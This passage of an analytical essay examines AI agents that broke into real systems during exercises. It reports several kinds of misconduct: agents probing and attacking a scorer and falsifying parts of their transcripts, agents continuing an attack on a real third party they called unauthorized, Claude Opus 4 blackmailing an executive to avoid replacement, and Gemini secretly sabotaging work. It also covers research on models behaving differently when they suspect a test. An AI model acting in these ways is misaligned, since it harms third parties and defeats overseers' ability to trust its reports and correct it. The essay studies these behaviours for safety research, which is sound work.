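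Many of the agents already had the right answer to their exercise, but believed that the scoring program would reject it unless they had found it in the intended way. According to METR, the attack seems to have been mainly an attempt to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check how answers were found, so the attack did not improve the agents' scores.

Alexei sees a game's score as a number on a screen. These agents treated the scorer and the records of their own runs as things they could investigate and try to alter. METR found small falsified passages in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. Sutton and Barto place the computation of the reward outside the agent, but the agent may still be able to alter it.

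In late July, Fortune (2026) reported that the AI had not known it was hacking, and quoted Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". The investigators' reports from August are compatible with Carreira's remark but contradict the claim that the AI did not know it was hacking. One agent wrote that attacking a third party was "arguably unauthorized", then argued for continuing because of the goal. Another hesitated to harm real infrastructure but resumed when a fellow agent posted "GO", which it treated as authorisation. Others called the attack unethical and refused to take part. Although the agents misunderstood the scorer's rules, at least some of them recognised that Hugging Face was not a simulation.

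Nobody can be sure how typical these passages are. METR's investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 transcripts. The transcripts were so long that the investigators had to leave much of the reading to AI systems, which they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI could also redact non-public information from their report, though METR says OpenAI removed nothing important without a note.

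### When a model writes that the situation is real

If the Claude models misbehaved because of a false belief, they should behave differently when they think a situation is real. Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) examined this in a fictional company. A model that managed the company's email learned that an executive planned to replace it and was having an affair. The researchers had removed gentler options so that blackmail looked like the only way to prevent the replacement.

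In 500 runs of one experiment, researchers told Claude Opus 4 to decide, before acting, whether it was in a test or a real deployment. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

| What the model stated | Share of runs | Number of runs | Blackmail |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The situation is real | 21.4% | 107 | 55.1%, or 59 runs |
| This is a test | 64.8% | 324 | 6.5%, or 21 runs |
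| Neither | 13.8% | 69 | Not given |

The model was over eight times as likely to blackmail the executive when it stated that the situation was real. This fits an agent that behaves well when it suspects it is being tested. An agent that behaves badly only because it thinks nobody can get hurt would probably show the opposite pattern.

The comparison does not establish that the belief caused the conduct, because the researchers didn't control whether the model called the situation real in a given run. Suppose a chance difference early in a run makes the model take the threat of replacement more seriously. It might then be more likely both to call the situation real and to resort to blackmail, even if neither affects the other. The model's statement may also not match the process in the network that drives its choice. Anthropic warns that a model's written reasoning can misrepresent how it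 reached its answer.

The researchers did control whether the model was instructed to consider the question. Without the instruction, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed in 86% of runs when it faced only replacement, and in 96% when its assigned goal also conflicted with the company's plans. With the instruction, the rate was at most 30%, even if every undecided run ended in blackmail. Raising the question therefore seems to have made a large difference. But the instruction also made the model deliberate, which might have reduced blackmail whatever it concluded.

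A newer study, *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026), found no clear link between suspicion of being tested and conduct. It placed Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro in a fictional research project to which the model had objected. The model secretly sabotaged the work in 11 of 20 runs. It did so in 7 of the 12 runs in which it voiced suspicion of a test and in 4 of the 8 in which it did not. The two rates would have been equal with one fewer act of sabotage in the first group.

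### How well models recognise tests

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 models recognise tests. It used records of 413 tests and 333 ordinary uses, including chats and programming sessions. After each record, a model answered up to five questions about whether the record came from a test, and the share of "test" answers became its score for that record. The overall result is the chance that a randomly chosen test gets a higher score than a randomly chosen ordinary use. Guessing would give 0.5 and perfect recognition would give 1.

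The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and newer models from each of three large developers did better than older ones. These scores measure how well a model can rank records when asked, not how often it raises the question unprompted or acts on the answer, which Li and colleagues treat as a separate matter.

A model can also rank records well and still call too many of them tests. In a smaller comparison of only ordinary programming records, models wrongly answered "test" 41% of the time when Claude Opus 4.5 had produced the record and 60% of the time when a Gemini model had. This kind of error matters most for a live system, because a model that makes it may treat real computers as part of a test. The difference between the two figures suggests that models judge partly by writing style, which is unrelated to whether anyone can get hurt.

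Models that suspect they are being tested often don't write it down. *Evaluation Awareness*, an unofficial summary of Anthropic's findings on Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model put such a suspicion into words in just 1.1% of its turns, while in 6.5% only its internal activity suggested that it was aware of a test. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) acknowledges that evaluation awareness limits what the company's safety tests can show about its newest model.

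To learn whether recognising a test affects an agent's behaviour, researchers have to alter that recognition directly. Anthropic did this with Claude Opus 4.6 by suppressing internal activity associated with recognising tests. The company reports modest increases in some kinds of bad behaviour, such as going along with harmful instructions, in a passage quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6*. The model may behave better when it suspects a test, or the same internal activity may help it recognise misuse, in which case suppressing it would make the model behave worse in real use too.

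Editing the written reasoning seems to matter less. *Verbalized vs Behavioral Eval-Awareness in Frontier and Frontier-Adjacent Reasoning Models* (Jonnalagadda, 2026), a draft report, cites work by Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff in which inserting or removing sentences about being tested had limited effects on what the models did next. A sentence such as "this is only a test" may therefore be a poor guide to what produced an action.

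### Did the agent mean to do harm?

An actor who fires a gun he believes is a prop pulls the trigger on purpose but does not wound anyone on purpose. If he noticed something odd about the gun and fired anyway, he was reckless. If he knew it was loaded, he does not have the excuse of a mistaken belief. The three Claude models differ in roughly this way, at least if their written reasoning is accurate. The internal research model stopped when it concluded that the target was real. Mythos 5 considered the danger and dismissed it on poor grounds. Opus 4.7 wrote that the system was real and continued.

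Being fairly sure that it is in a simulation does little to excuse an agent for risking great harm. Suppose an agent values the flag at 10 and damage to a real company at −1,000. If the chance that the company is real is p, the expected damage is 1,000p, which exceeds the value of the flag when p is above 1%. An agent that is 95% sure it is in a simulation should therefore stop, or at least find out more. If it goes ahead despite the 5% chance that the company is real, it must be giving the damage much less weight than 1,000.

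On Butlin's view, the break-ins were actions if the models had learned to break into computers because doing so led to rewards. The damage to a real company played no part in that learning, so it was a by-product and not a goal, like a collision between the hospital trolley and a visitor. But this history doesn't explain why one model stopped and another continued. To explain that, Butlin would need his separate account of acting for reasons, which says that a system acts on the facts as it represents them. On that account, a model that represented the target as simulated would have broken in for a mistaken reason.

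Jaeger would say that the algorithm intended nothing, because an algorithm doesn't want or need anything, and that only the staff who ran the tests could have intended or neglected anything. This view avoids excusing people by blaming a program, but the developers still need a way to describe the difference between the models, because they want the next one not to repeat the behavior.

If a model's intentions depend on the description that best predicts its behaviour, we can compare two descriptions: that it wants the flag but avoids harming real people, and that it wants the flag whoever gets hurt. The first fits the internal research model better, and the second fits Opus 4.7 better. Both predict that Mythos 5 would continue as long as it believed the internet was simulated, so the incident doesn't show which is right. One way to find out, based on Kenton and colleagues' approach, is to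 change what the action does, make sure the model has learned of the change, and see whether it acts differently.

Chan and colleagues' measure of agency depends on how directly a model affects the world, not on what it believes about its surroundings. They would also leave the responsibility with the people who failed to check the connection. The companies lost control of real data, whether or not Chalmers is right that virtual objects are real. But an agent's beliefs still matter to someone who judges it by its effects, because they help predict what it will do next. Accurate instructions may be enough to stop an agent that is mistaken about its surroundings, while an indifferent agent needs a barrier.

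Six runs on three kinds of exercise can't show whether a model didn't know its targets were real or didn't care, and Anthropic notes that the incidents were not a controlled comparison. A better test would use a properly sealed network of invented companies. Researchers would randomly tell the model in some runs that the companies were simulated, and in others that they were real and outside the exercise. In a third group of runs, evidence that a company was real would appear halfway through, and the researchers would count how many further steps the model took against it.

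If the model stopped in nearly every run once it had reason to think the company was real, ignorance would better explain the earlier harm. If it continued in most runs, it would have been willing to cause the harm, even if that wasn't its aim. Runs in which the model continued only after writing that the real company must be part of the exercise would be harder to classify. Researchers could repeat those runs with an instruction that ruled out this excuse.

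The weakness of this test is that the companies would be invented, and a model good at recognising tests might not believe they are real. Researchers could look for internal signs that the model suspects a simulation and analyse those runs separately. They could also strengthen or weaken that internal activity at random while leaving the instructions unchanged. If the model stopped more often when its suspicion was weakened, without becoming more cautious about everything else, that would be good evidence that its beliefs about what is real affect what it is willing to do.
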